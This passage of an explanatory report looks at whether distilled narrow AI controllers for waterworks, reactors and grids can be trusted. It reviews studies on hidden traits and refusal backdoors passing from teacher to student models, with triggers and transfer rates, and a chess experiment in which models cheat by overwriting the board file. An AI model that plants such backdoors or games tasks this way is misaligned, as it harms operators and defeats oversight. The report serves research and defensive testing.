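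Dubiński and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a certain trigger. A backdoored pump controller might work normally for years and then stop the pumps when two sensors show a particular pair of values. In the experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences and probabilities answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the others. The rate ranged from 15% to 39% across three students. Students trained on sampled text alone needed 50 times as many sequences to pick up the backdoor, and their rate reached 17% at most.

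The last experiment used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. The researchers adjusted a teacher's internal activations so that it tried to cheat almost every time, then trained students on number sequences and the teacher's probabilities for them. The students cheated or tried to in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the unmodified model, and nobody could have spotted this tendency by reading the number sequences. It resembles the behavior of the agents that looked for ways around their exercises in July 2026.

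In all these cases, the student and teacher started from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, and do not claim to know how often it happens in commercial training. They also used some unusual settings, such as fine-tuning only certain layers.

Ordinary training settings can matter just as much. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time when they fine-tuned all its parameters, but 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest adapter, a set of added parameters that leaves the original ones fixed. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference. The researchers suggest that a restricted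 update has little capacity to memorize individual examples, so training favors one simple change that fits them all, and that the teacher's preference is such a change. Adapters are a popular way to save computing power, and the reactor model built on SmolLM2 used one.

### Which backdoors get through

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. It then distilled each teacher into a student of the same size and a smaller one, using either the teacher's sampled text or its probabilities. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for undistilled models.

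Training on the teacher's probabilities passed on much more of the refusal behavior. In the most successful case, students learned from these probabilities on ordinary questions, and the trigger consisted of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". The Gemma student that was the same size as its teacher refused 85.5% of triggered requests, the smaller Gemma student 56.5%, and the smaller Qwen student 19%. Because these words also occur in ordinary questions, students could pick up traces of the teacher's reaction to them. When the trigger was a rare invented word, the smaller Gemma student refused only 17% of triggered requests.

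Mansurov and colleagues report that exam knowledge, by contrast, passed from teacher to student even through sampled number sequences. Some of this evidence is thin. On a set of hard science questions, the smaller Qwen student gained 3.5 points from the numbers of a teacher trained on the test questions themselves and 2.0 points from those of an ordinary teacher, a difference of about three questions. The result was clearer on an easier science test, for which the teacher had trained only on separate practice questions. The same student scored 56% after training on that teacher's numbers and 47% after training on the ordinary teacher's. The Gemma students barely changed on that test, and the researchers ran most of their experiments only once.

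A student's backdoor can also differ from its teacher's. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied the case of a developer who distills a smaller model from a teacher someone else trained. The trigger, the string "tq", appeared in 150 of the 3,000 distillation prompts. Qwen teachers trained to refuse requests ending in "tq" also refused requests ending in almost any other two letters. Their students still refused 95% of the time for "tq", but only 44% of the time for other pairs of letters.

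Gemma teachers trained in the same way often responded to "tq" in the middle of a request as well as at the end. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of requests with the trigger in the middle, but 85% to 88% with the trigger at the end. Someone who tested such a student only with the trigger in the middle could easily and mistakenly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

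Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher, when Sumit and colleagues trained them on human-written answers and used the fixed refusal as the answer to the 150 triggered prompts. An attacker who can plant prompts and answers in a vendor's training data may therefore not need to tamper with the teacher.

Sumit and colleagues found no transfer in any model family when no prompts contained the trigger. This does not necessarily conflict with Mansurov and colleagues' results, because the two teams counted different things. Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the exact sentence the teacher had learned. All of Mansurov and colleagues' students would have scored zero on a similar exact-wording test, even the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests, because they refused in their own words. Keeping triggers out of the prompts is thus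 a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it stops every form of a backdoor is weak. Mansurov and colleagues did not test other inserted strings, so some of the students' refusals may have been reactions to any odd insertion.

### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Testing for an inherited trait is easy if someone knows what to look for. Egan and colleagues designed STIFLE to find one without that knowledge. The method has a teacher model produce data for several tasks, then fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change all the copies in similar ways, while the skills needed for each task should change them by different amounts.

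STIFLE therefore looks for a direction in which the changes are consistent across copies. In the simplest case, it weights each direction by the average change divided by the variance. If three copies moved by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along a trait's direction and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill's, the trait's direction would get more weight, even though the average change along the skill's direction is larger.

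| | Average change | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Skill | 5 | 10.7 | 0.47 |

The skill accounts for more of the average change, but the trait gets over 300 times as much weight as the skill. Engineers can then amplify the direction they have found to see how the model's behavior changes, or subtract it to remove the trait.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, subtraction removed preferences for particular animals with little effect on the tasks. Exaggeration made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let an engineer identify the trait. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences and left backdoors to future work. A backdoor may well break the method's main assumption, because it affects the model's behavior only when its trigger is present. STIFLE also returns a direction even when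 there is no trait to find, so an engineer still has to judge the result.

### When a capability goes and when it stays

Lee and colleagues used a teacher that had already unlearned Korean, so its outputs on Korean text gave the student little to learn from. Dubiński and colleagues used teachers that retained all their skills, but prompted them about something else. The two results are compatible, and the outcome of distillation depends heavily on which skills the teacher still has.

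The evidence is mixed on how much shared starting parameters matter. When Dubiński and colleagues used a student from a different model family, its letter counting did not improve. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that lists of numbers did not transfer animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some transfer between models that differed in their initial parameters, training data, size or design.

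With sampled numbers, the effect was usually small. Tang and colleagues counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did. Among Pythia models, 97% of students that shared a base model with their teacher did so, and the typical student in this group became 35 percentage points more likely to name the animal. With different initial parameters and a different order of training data, 19% did so, and the typical gain was 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues measured shifts in probability across thousands of runs, so they could detect effects too small to show up in a survey of favorite animals.

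When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this probably came from the probabilities of the animal names, which the student receives even when the text never mentions an animal. When Tang and colleagues trained on only the teacher's top choices and left those names out, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

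| Experiment | Student starts from | Student learns from | Teacher still has the trait? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Korean and arithmetic | Random parameters | Probabilities | Suppressed | Slow relearning |
| Dubiński and colleagues, numerical skill | Same base model | Probabilities | Yes | Partly inherited |
| Same skill | Same base model | Sampled text | Yes | Not inherited |
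| Dubiński and colleagues, letter counting | Different base model | Sampled text | Yes | Not inherited |
| Mansurov and colleagues, refusal backdoor | Smaller model, same family | Probabilities | Yes | Up to 56.5% |
| Same backdoor | Smaller model, same family | Sampled text | Yes | Not inherited |
| Tang and colleagues, liking for bears | Different model | Probabilities | Yes | Inherited in 26 of 30 pairs |

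Distillation is therefore most likely to remove a capability when the student starts from random parameters and the teacher no longer displays the capability. The student is most likely to inherit a trait when the teacher still has it and the student shares the teacher's base model and learns from the teacher's probabilities. Starting from random parameters may not be enough to prevent inheritance. Tang and colleagues found that a Pythia model acquired hardly any preference after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but could acquire one after 4,000. A new student trained long enough to become a competent language model would probably pass that point too.

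This also weakens Lee's suggestion, made after the paper, that distilling a deceptive model into a new student might produce an honest one. Part of Lee's reasoning was that hidden traits seemed to pass from teacher to student only when the two shared starting parameters. If a deceptive teacher's probabilities still give some weight to dishonest answers, a new student could learn those answers.

### What a vendor would probably do

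A vendor that builds a control model from a commercial general model can usually access the teacher's text, but not its parameters or full probabilities. If the student is a language model, the vendor is unlikely to want to pay to train it from random parameters. The vendor will therefore probably take a pretrained student with openly available parameters and train it on text sampled from a teacher that has not undergone unlearning. According to Mansurov and colleagues, DeepSeek did much the same when it trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning data from its R1 model.

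Under these conditions, hidden traits should pass only weakly from teacher to student if the two models come from different families. But the student keeps much of what it learned in its own pretraining, so the utility still has a fine-tuned general model. The capabilities left over from that pretraining are probably a bigger concern than anything hidden in the teacher's text.

If the vendor instead uses an openly available teacher and a smaller model from the same family, it can train the student on the teacher's output probabilities, which usually makes a better student but also passes on more hidden behavior. A safer design is a small controller that starts from random parameters, reads a dozen sensors and outputs one of three pump commands. It never learns language, and any inherited trait could only show up as a bad command. It could still copy a teacher's slight tendency to choose the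 wrong command.

An operator could ask the vendor:

- Did the student start from random parameters? If not, which model did it start from, and is that model related to the teacher?
- Did the student learn from sampled text or from probabilities?
- Which capabilities did the vendor unlearn in the teacher before distillation, and how quickly does the finished student relearn them compared with a model that was never taught them?
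- Where did the training prompts and answers come from, and could an outsider have added to them? In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, 150 triggered prompts were enough.
- Has the vendor compared teacher and student on the same inputs, with suspicious strings or readings in several positions and harmless ones for comparison? Sumit and colleagues also recommend training a student on the same data without the teacher, to show where a backdoor came from. These tests can only find triggers that someone thinks to try, so a good result is no reason to let the distilled model override the station's trip device.

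## How narrow models fail outside their training conditions

A distilled pump controller could meet every requirement on a buyer's list and still run the pumps badly in the rare conditions when good control matters most. Critics doubt that narrowed models are as reliable as general ones mainly because their training may not have covered such conditions.

### Brittleness, error, drift and underspecification

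Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions leave the model's operating envelope. Suppose a water demand forecaster trained only on mild winters is usually within 3% of actual demand. In the first hard frost, some pipes burst, and residents leave their taps running to keep other pipes from freezing. Demand rises by half, but the forecaster predicts normal demand for a January night because its training data has no examples of cold weather raising demand.

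The model's usual 3% error occurs under conditions like those in its training data. Engineers can measure this error on data they kept out of training and allow for it, for instance by keeping some extra water in the tank. But they can't use that measurement to estimate the error during the frost. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, define generalization as accurate prediction on new data "drawn from the same underlying distribution", and data from a night of burst pipes comes from a different one.

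Drift is a slow change in the plant that makes a model's training data out of date. If wear reduces a pump's output by 1% every month, the pump delivers about 89% as much after a year, and a tank that took four hours to fill takes four and a half. Engineers can detect drift by regularly comparing predictions with results and correct it by retraining the model, though this may also restore capabilities that the model had unlearned. Unlike drift, brittleness can appear suddenly, with no gradual decline for engineers to notice.

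Underspecification means that models which test equally well behave differently in use, because the training data did not specify what they should learn. Lavie and colleagues explain that a network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways, and that details of its design and training determine which one it learns. In the simplest linear models, training that starts with all weights at zero finds the solution with the smallest weights.

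Suppose a tank has two level sensors that always agreed in the training data, and a model estimates the level as

level = w₁ × (sensor 1) + w₂ × (sensor 2)

Any two weights that add to 1 fit the data perfectly, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If another engineer trains the same model on the same readings but stores sensor 2's readings in feet, the smallest weights that fit are 0.085 and 0.279. Because a meter is 3.28 feet, sensor 2 then determines over 90% of the estimate.

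Both models are perfect in testing. Then sensor 2 sticks at 4 meters while the real level falls to 2 meters, the level at which the pump should start. The first model estimates 3.0 meters and the second estimates 3.8, so neither starts the pump. The second model's error is 1.8 meters, almost as large as the broken sensor's error of 2 meters.

A model with only one task isn't necessarily brittle, as the global weather model shows. But utilities have few records of serious failures, so a model trained only on one plant's history will often be reliable only in a narrow range of conditions.

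### Why rare conditions matter so much in control

Imagine that a waterworks has one abnormal day in every 1,000. A control failure on an ordinary day costs $1,000, because an operator notices and steps in. On an abnormal day, it costs $1 million. The waterworks can choose between two controllers:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on an ordinary day | 0.1% | 0.3% |
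| Chance of failure on an abnormal day | 50% | 5% |
| Success rate over all days | 99.85% | 99.70% |
| Average cost of failures per day | $501 | $53 |

Controller A has the higher success rate, but its failures cost more than nine times as much. A test on 2,000 randomly chosen days would include about two abnormal days, far too few to show the difference.

Rare conditions also tend to occur together. A storm can cut the power, flood a sensor and fill the control room's screens with alarms within the same hour, so the people who would normally catch the model's mistakes are busy. A controller's mistakes also affect the conditions it faces next. If it lets a tank run dry, it must then manage an empty tank, which may be even further from anything in its training data. And if a utility installs the same controller at forty stations, all forty may fail in the same storm.

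### A reactor controller in simulation

In their reactor study, Lee and colleagues describe in detail the failures of a model they made from SmolLM2-360M to move control rods. Rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them lowers the power. The simulated reactor has two groups of rods, called banks. In the main experiments, every trial starts with bank 1 fully withdrawn, at step 180, and bank 2 partly inserted, at step 100.

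For each power change, the model writes a single command that gives each bank a position, a start time and a speed. The KOMODO simulator carries out the command and returns the final power. The model receives no readings while the command runs, so it can't correct a bad command.

The researchers trained versions of the model on three amounts of simulated data and tested each on 2,000 new trials:

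| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target power | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More data clearly helped. For comparison, a rule that moved the rods in proportion to the requested change came within 5% in 40.7% of trials. A better rule, with different multipliers for small, medium and large increases and decreases, did so in 75.8%. It succeeded in only 16.9% of large decreases, where the rods were already so deep that inserting them further had little effect, but it succeeded every time in four of the other five situations. Those four must include small increases, small decreases or both, whereas the language model succeeded in only 86% of small changes overall.

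Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are weak baselines and that stronger conventional methods exist, such as model-predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to search for the best command. They plan to compare their own model with such methods in later work.

### Where the reactor model failed

The version trained on 100,000 scenarios missed the 5% band in 53 of 2,000 trials. In nearly all of these, it had moved both banks at once. It tried this 75 times and succeeded 23 times. (The paper also gives slightly lower success rates for moving one bank, but those would imply about 70 failures in all, more than it reports.)

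In Lee and colleagues' trials, the model succeeded every time the task called for a power change of 10% or more, so all its failures were on smaller changes. At least 52 of its 75 two-bank moves were therefore small adjustments, where there was the least reason to move both banks. These results cast doubt on their suggestion that the model uses two-bank moves only in cases that need them, as an experienced operator would.

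The 5% band is also easy to meet when the requested change is small. If the requested changes were spread evenly between zero and 10%, a controller that never moved the rods would finish within 5% of the target about half the time. An 86% success rate is less impressive against that baseline.

The model developed a strong preference of its own for moving only one bank at a time, usually bank 2. The paper's detailed results show that 96.1% of its commands moved only one bank, and 76.1% moved only bank 2. The abstract puts the use of this "single-bank strategy" at 95%. In the training data, the corresponding shares were about 60% for either bank alone and 30% for bank 2 alone. The preference is sensible for a reactor that always starts with bank 2 in the position where a small movement has the most effect.

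The figures for the worst errors conflict. One passage reports a worst error of under 2%, while another reports errors above 7.22% in 1% of trials. The larger figure must be closer to the truth, because the error exceeded 5% in 53 trials. No error exceeded 10% in the 2,000 trials, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that errors that large occur in fewer than about one in 670 trials. This bound applies only to trials like the ones tested.

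### New starting positions and a second simulator

An obvious test of brittleness would be to run the trained model with the rods starting from different positions. The main model doesn't take rod positions as an input, so it can't adapt its command to them. A command to put bank 2 at step 95 moves it only five steps from the usual start, but if the bank starts at step 180, the same command drives it in by 85 steps.

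Lee and colleagues ran that test on a new version of the model, not the main one. They trained the new version on 50,000 scenarios with the usual start and 50,000 with a mirrored start (bank 1 at step 100 and bank 2 at step 180), and gave it the rod positions as inputs.

| Version | Start | Within 1% | Within 5% | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | Usual | 92.0% | 97.4% | Conflicting figures |
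| New version | Usual | 67.3% | 99.6% | 10.5% |
| New version | Mirrored | 58.4% | 90.3% | 21.2% |

The new version adapted to the start, moving only bank 1 in 41.4% of trials from the mirrored start and 18.4% from the usual one. From the usual start, it also almost stopped moving both banks at once, doing so in only two of 2,000 trials, which probably explains why it beat the main version at the 5% level. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results from the mirrored start to the reactor's geometry. Bank 1 controls six rod assemblies and bank 2 only four, so each step of bank 1 has a larger effect.

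These results are fairly encouraging for narrow models, because they show that engineers can make a model handle more conditions by adding them to its training data, without making it capable of other tasks. The new version was less precise, although it also had only half as many examples of the usual start to learn from. But both starts were in the training data, so the experiment can't show what the model would do from a third.

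The result on a second simulator, PyRK, has the same limitation. The model came within 1% of the target more than 94% of the time, but it had been retrained on 10,000 PyRK scenarios, with a simpler command of two numbers. All the training commands lowered the power. The result shows that the training method works with more than one simulator, but not that a model trained on one reactor can run another.

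Lee and colleagues also varied the time between the command and the power measurement from 60 to 100 seconds. A version trained for this came within 5% in 83.4% of trials and within 1% in 22.4%. They attribute the drop to the harder task, but a shortage of examples seems a better explanation. This version learned from 10,000 scenarios, and the fixed-time model trained on the same number did about equally well, at 83.9% and 26.2%.

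Lee and colleagues say their study does not address off-nominal operation, sensor faults or uncertainty, the conditions that worry critics most. They propose the model as one component of a plant with other layers of protection. The model provides no confidence estimate with its commands, so an operator can't tell which ones are well supported by the training data.

### What compression can destroy unseen

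Compressing a controller to fit a pumping station's small computer can ruin its performance even under ordinary conditions. An average score can hide this damage, just as it can hide brittleness outside the training conditions.

In *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026) compressed small models that solve puzzles by running the same block of network repeatedly, improving the answer each time. One of the models marks the route through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. The researchers recorded how many cells each model got right and how many puzzles it solved without error.

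| Model | Maze cells right | Mazes solved | Sudoku cells right | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5% | 86.8% | 87.5% | 69.1% |
| Distilled student | 87.3% | 0% | 54.8% | 0% |
| Original with a quarter pruned | 86.4% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |

A student that scores 87.3% may be unable to solve mazes. In a maze of 900 cells, that score means about 114 wrong cells. A long route could easily cover that many, so a student that copied the walls and drew no route might get a similar score.

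The original model's errors, by contrast, are all in the 13.2% of mazes that it fails. It gets 0.5% of cells wrong overall, or 4.5 per maze, so the failed mazes have about 34 wrong cells each on average. An average over all cells doesn't show whether a model solves most mazes perfectly or makes a few mistakes in every maze.

Some control tasks also fail if a single step goes wrong. Suppose that starting a large pump takes 20 steps, and that opening a valve too late can damage the pump even if the other 19 steps are correct. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would complete the whole sequence correctly only 54% of the time.

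The student was extremely small, which limits what the experiment shows about distillation in general. It had 855,000 parameters, about an eighth of the original's 6.82 million, and it made a single pass where the original makes many. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (Jim, Kolawole and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a single-pass student can't reproduce a repeated calculation, and that models of this size have too little redundancy to survive pruning. The experiment also included only one distillation run. A larger student that repeats its calculation might do much better.

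Quantization, which rounds the parameters, did far less harm. Jim and colleagues found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce performance, with 87.1% of mazes solved compared with 87.0% before. The results at 4 bits depended on the model and the method. Two Sudoku models of different designs solved 74.6% and 73.1% of puzzles at full precision. Those scores would have given an engineer no reason to expect that, after the simplest kind of 4-bit rounding, the first would solve 6.4% and the second 68.3%.

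The simple method spaces the allowed values equally across a whole table of parameters. If the largest parameter is 1, the allowed values are about 0.14 apart, so a row whose parameters all lie between −0.05 and 0.05 rounds to zero. In the model that failed, the widest row of one table had about 20 times the range of the narrowest. Giving each row its own spacing brought the model back to 74.5% without retraining.

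Partial damage is even easier to miss. On a set of 400 abstract grid puzzles, simple 4-bit rounding lowered the share of correct cells only from 91.5% to 89.2%, but it cut the number of puzzles solved from 115 to 74.

A model's internal health check can miss damage caused by compression. Kolawole and colleagues tested a language model that repeats a calculation until the result stops changing. Engineers normally take a very small remaining change as a sign that the calculation worked. In one badly compressed copy, the remaining change was 481 times smaller than in the original, but the calculation had settled on a wrong answer and the copy's predictions were useless. A better check is to run the original and compressed models on the same inputs and compare their complete results.

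### Waymo's record and the closed freeway

Marcus cited Waymo's driverless taxis, which are already in use, as an example of narrow AI that won't deceive or blackmail anyone, but their AI is derived from a broader model than that suggests. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company first builds a large model of driving, then adapts it into separate teacher models for driving, simulating traffic and judging how well a car drove. The teachers are too big to run in a car, so Waymo distills the driving teacher into a smaller student model that can. A separate layer in the car checks each path the student proposes.

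Waymo trained one part of its large model to understand rare scenes, with help from Gemini, Google's general model. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this part can prompt the car to turn around. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that models of this kind are too slow for real-time control, so a faster part handles moment-to-moment driving. Waymo also reports moving from many small models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, to a few larger ones because the collection had become impossible to maintain. Waymo does not say what else the student model in the car can do, so "specialized" is a safer word than "narrow".

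Waymo's self-driving system has a very good safety record. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the distance as 271 million miles and cautions that the result depends on the method. The 82% and 841 figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

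This was Waymo's own analysis, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that, in the same study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The overall rate implies only about 64 Waymo crashes, so some of the difference between cities may be chance.

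On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, its second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

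The good record and the ban are compatible. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody doesn't appear in the injury figures. Even if closures did cause crashes, the average would barely change. If one mile in 10,000 passed a closure and the cars were 20 times as likely to crash there, their overall crash rate would rise by only about 0.2%.

It is less clear that the failures show brittleness in the strict sense. Roadworks are a familiar hazard, and Waymo had already tried to correct the problem, so its engineers had considered closures. Freeway closures may have been near the edge of the training conditions, with too few examples to learn from, or the cars may have had a high rate of ordinary error there. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

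Three Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake at the same closure, as one would expect of cars running the same driving software. A utility's identical pump controllers could fail together in the same way. The onboard check also did not keep the cars out of the closure. Waymo says this check compares planned paths with physical limits and traffic laws and looks for possible collisions. But a smooth path into an empty lane breaks no physical limit and hits nothing, so a check can reject it only if it detects that the lane is closed.

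### Testing a controller for a grid or a waterworks

A water utility can look for its controller's weak points by simulating a changed network, a faulty sensor or extreme weather, since it can't run a test on the scale of 271 million miles of driving. For the pumping station, engineers could close a main, freeze the level reading at three meters, or combine a hard frost with a power cut. A grid operator could take a transmission line out of service or give the controller an outdated map of the network.

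The reactor study suggests how to arrange such tests. Engineers should first leave a condition out of training entirely and measure how badly the controller handles it. They can then add the condition to the training data, as Lee and colleagues did with the mirrored start, and test again to see whether more data can fix the brittleness.

Engineers should list the results separately for each condition, with the worst outcome as well as the average. They should also score complete events, such as whether the tank stayed within its limits all night, because a controller can be right in 99% of minutes and still let the tank run dry. Like the relearning test, these tests need to use the compressed version of the controller that will run at the station.

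Simulation can cover only the faults that somebody thinks of, and even those can combine in too many ways to test them all. With 30 pipes that might close, 12 sensors that might fail and five kinds of extreme weather, there are 1,800 ways to combine one of each. A utility will therefore always install a controller that hasn't been tested under some conditions, and recognizing those conditions in time is a separate problem.

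The fixed rule that the controller replaces should go through the same tests, because it also has an operating envelope. If the level sensor freezes at three meters, the two-meter and four-meter rule will never start an idle pump, however low the water falls. A model that also reads pressure and flow might detect the fault, or it might have learned to rely on the level sensor alone. Only a test with that sensor frozen would reveal this reliance.

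## Whether general models cope better with unusual conditions

Suppose the level sensor at the pumping station freezes at three meters during a hard frost, a combination that nobody simulated. A controller trained only on this station's records has no example of this. An experienced operator may never have seen it either, but knows that sensors ice up, that people leave their taps running in a frost, and that a full tank should not stay at exactly three meters for six hours. Supporters of general models argue that broad training supplies such background knowledge, and that a utility gives it up when it narrows the model.

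### The case for general models

The argument for general models is that a single plant has few records of unusual conditions. A waterworks may have one serious failure in ten years, but engineers have written a great deal about failures at thousands of other plants, and a language model's training covers much of it. Engineers can train a narrow model on more conditions, as with the second starting position in the reactor study, but they have to think of each condition first. A general model may already contain useful knowledge about a problem that nobody at the utility anticipated.

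General models can also use a plant's emergency procedures, maintenance logs and shift notes directly, because these are all text. A language model can find the relevant step in a procedure, compare it with the current alarms and explain why it recommends closing a valve. An operator who doubts the answer can ask a follow-up question, which is impossible with a controller that only outputs "start pump 2".

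Another argument for general models is maintenance. Many small utilities have no machine-learning specialist, so their realistic alternative to a general model may be a narrow one that a contractor built five years ago and nobody has retrained since. Thousands of customers test a widely used general model every day, and its developer can fix a flaw for all of them at once. Waymo gave a similar reason for replacing its many small models with a few larger ones.

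Even if all of this is true, general models could still be worse at control. A model that knows about frozen sensors is little help if it responds too late or handles the same fault inconsistently.

### Forecasting demand in ordinary weeks

Electricity demand offers the most direct comparison, because several teams have tested broadly trained and site-trained forecasters on the same records. The broadly trained forecasters, called time-series foundation models, learn from large collections of number sequences from fields such as finance, health care, retail and energy. They can then predict the next values in a sequence from a new site without further training.

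*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared foundation models with two standard methods on 54 energy datasets. The best foundation model, Chronos-2, had a median error of 0.472 on a normalized scale. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had a median error of 0.611, even though it had been trained on each site's full history and Chronos-2 had not been trained on the sites at all.

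*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) looked more closely at when each kind does better. The study compared next-day forecasts from four foundation models and four neural networks trained separately for each grid. It used five years of hourly demand from each of three grids and kept the last year for testing. In some tests, the models also received advance information, mainly temperatures, with random errors of different sizes added. The table shows the average percentage error of Chronos-2, fine-tuned on each grid, and of TimesNet, the best of the four neural networks.

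| Advance information | New England: Chronos-2 | New England: TimesNet | California: Chronos-2 | California: TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23% | 4.02% | 2.55% | 3.08% |
| Perfect | 1.67% | 1.91% | 2.13% | 2.40% |
| With typical forecast errors | 2.46% | 2.19% | 2.60% | 2.50% |
| With errors five times as large | 7.29% | 5.17% | 3.75% | 3.72% |

"Typical" here means the size of the errors that a simple statistical forecast made on the same data. Chronos-2 had lower errors than TimesNet when the advance information was good, but higher errors when it was poor, and the third grid showed the same pattern. Kaljevic and colleagues conclude that TimesNet is more robust, but the first row of the table suggests that running Chronos-2 without the advance information is a better option. When that information was very bad, Chronos-2 had a lower error without it than either model had with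 it, on all three grids. An operator who knows that the weather forecast has failed should therefore stop feeding it to the model, although it is difficult to know this in time.

Broad training alone did not guarantee good forecasts. Without advance information, two of the other foundation models, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex, did worse than TimesNet on at least two of the three grids. They used only past demand, while TimesNet also used past weather. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025), a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained from scratch, predicted electricity consumption better than a fine-tuned TimesFM. Obermeier and colleagues also cite an earlier study of electricity prices in five European markets, in which specialized methods consistently outperformed the foundation models, although those models received no additional inputs such as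 weather.

The advantage of broad training is clearest where local records are short. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports that foundation models, after training on 20% of the local data, often made smaller errors than two conventional kinds of neural network trained on all of it. More local data still helped, reducing TimesFM's error on wind power from 8.5% with a fifth of the data to 3.8% with the full set.

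These results are good evidence for broad training, but not for putting a language model in the control room. Chronos-2 learned from data in many fields, but it can only continue sequences of numbers. Someone who obtained its parameters could use it to forecast shop sales, but not to write a fraudulent email or attack a computer. By the definition used here, it is a narrow model with one task and unusually varied training data. A utility can therefore use it for forecasting and get much of the benefit that supporters of general models promise, without the capabilities that worry their critics.

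### Peaks, cold snaps and storms

A lower average error over a year is weak evidence that a model does better on the worst days. Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues therefore scored high-demand periods separately in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026). They counted a half hour as high-demand if demand reached at least 80% of its near-maximum level over the previous two weeks. Their data covered 115 postal regions in Switzerland, and 387 substations and 485 local power lines in Britain.

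In these periods, Chronos-2 had an average error of 4.5% for the Swiss regions, compared with 9.1% for XGBoost. On the local lines, the errors were 16.1% and 20.0%. The comparison favored Chronos-2, which received the most recent 90 days of data before each forecast. XGBoost was trained on a fixed 90-day block, so it forecast autumn demand using data from the previous winter. For the Swiss regions, a plain average of the past seven days had an error of 6.8%, lower than XGBoost's. The researchers also set Chronos-2 to forecast somewhat above the middle of its predicted range, which helps at peaks. Over all hours on the local lines, the seven-day average did slightly better than Chronos-2.

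Daily peaks are also routine events rather than emergencies, and results from less regular conditions are less encouraging. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that foundation models beat the chosen baselines on local peaks, but that a minority of their forecasts had large errors. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) tested site-trained and foundation models through a sudden start to the heating season. Every model missed the jump in demand, including those that received the actual temperature. Households decide when to switch on their heaters, and a model cannot determine that timing from broad training or accurate temperature data.

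Winter Storm Uri, which caused days of blackouts in Texas in February 2021, would be a much better test. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) compared site-trained models by the range in which each expected demand to fall 90% of the time. During the storm, actual demand stayed within that range 58.3% of the time for a conventional network and 88.9% of the time for a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty. A site-trained model therefore does not have to become overconfident in a storm. (Coverage alone doesn't show that a range is useful, since a very wide one would contain almost anything.)

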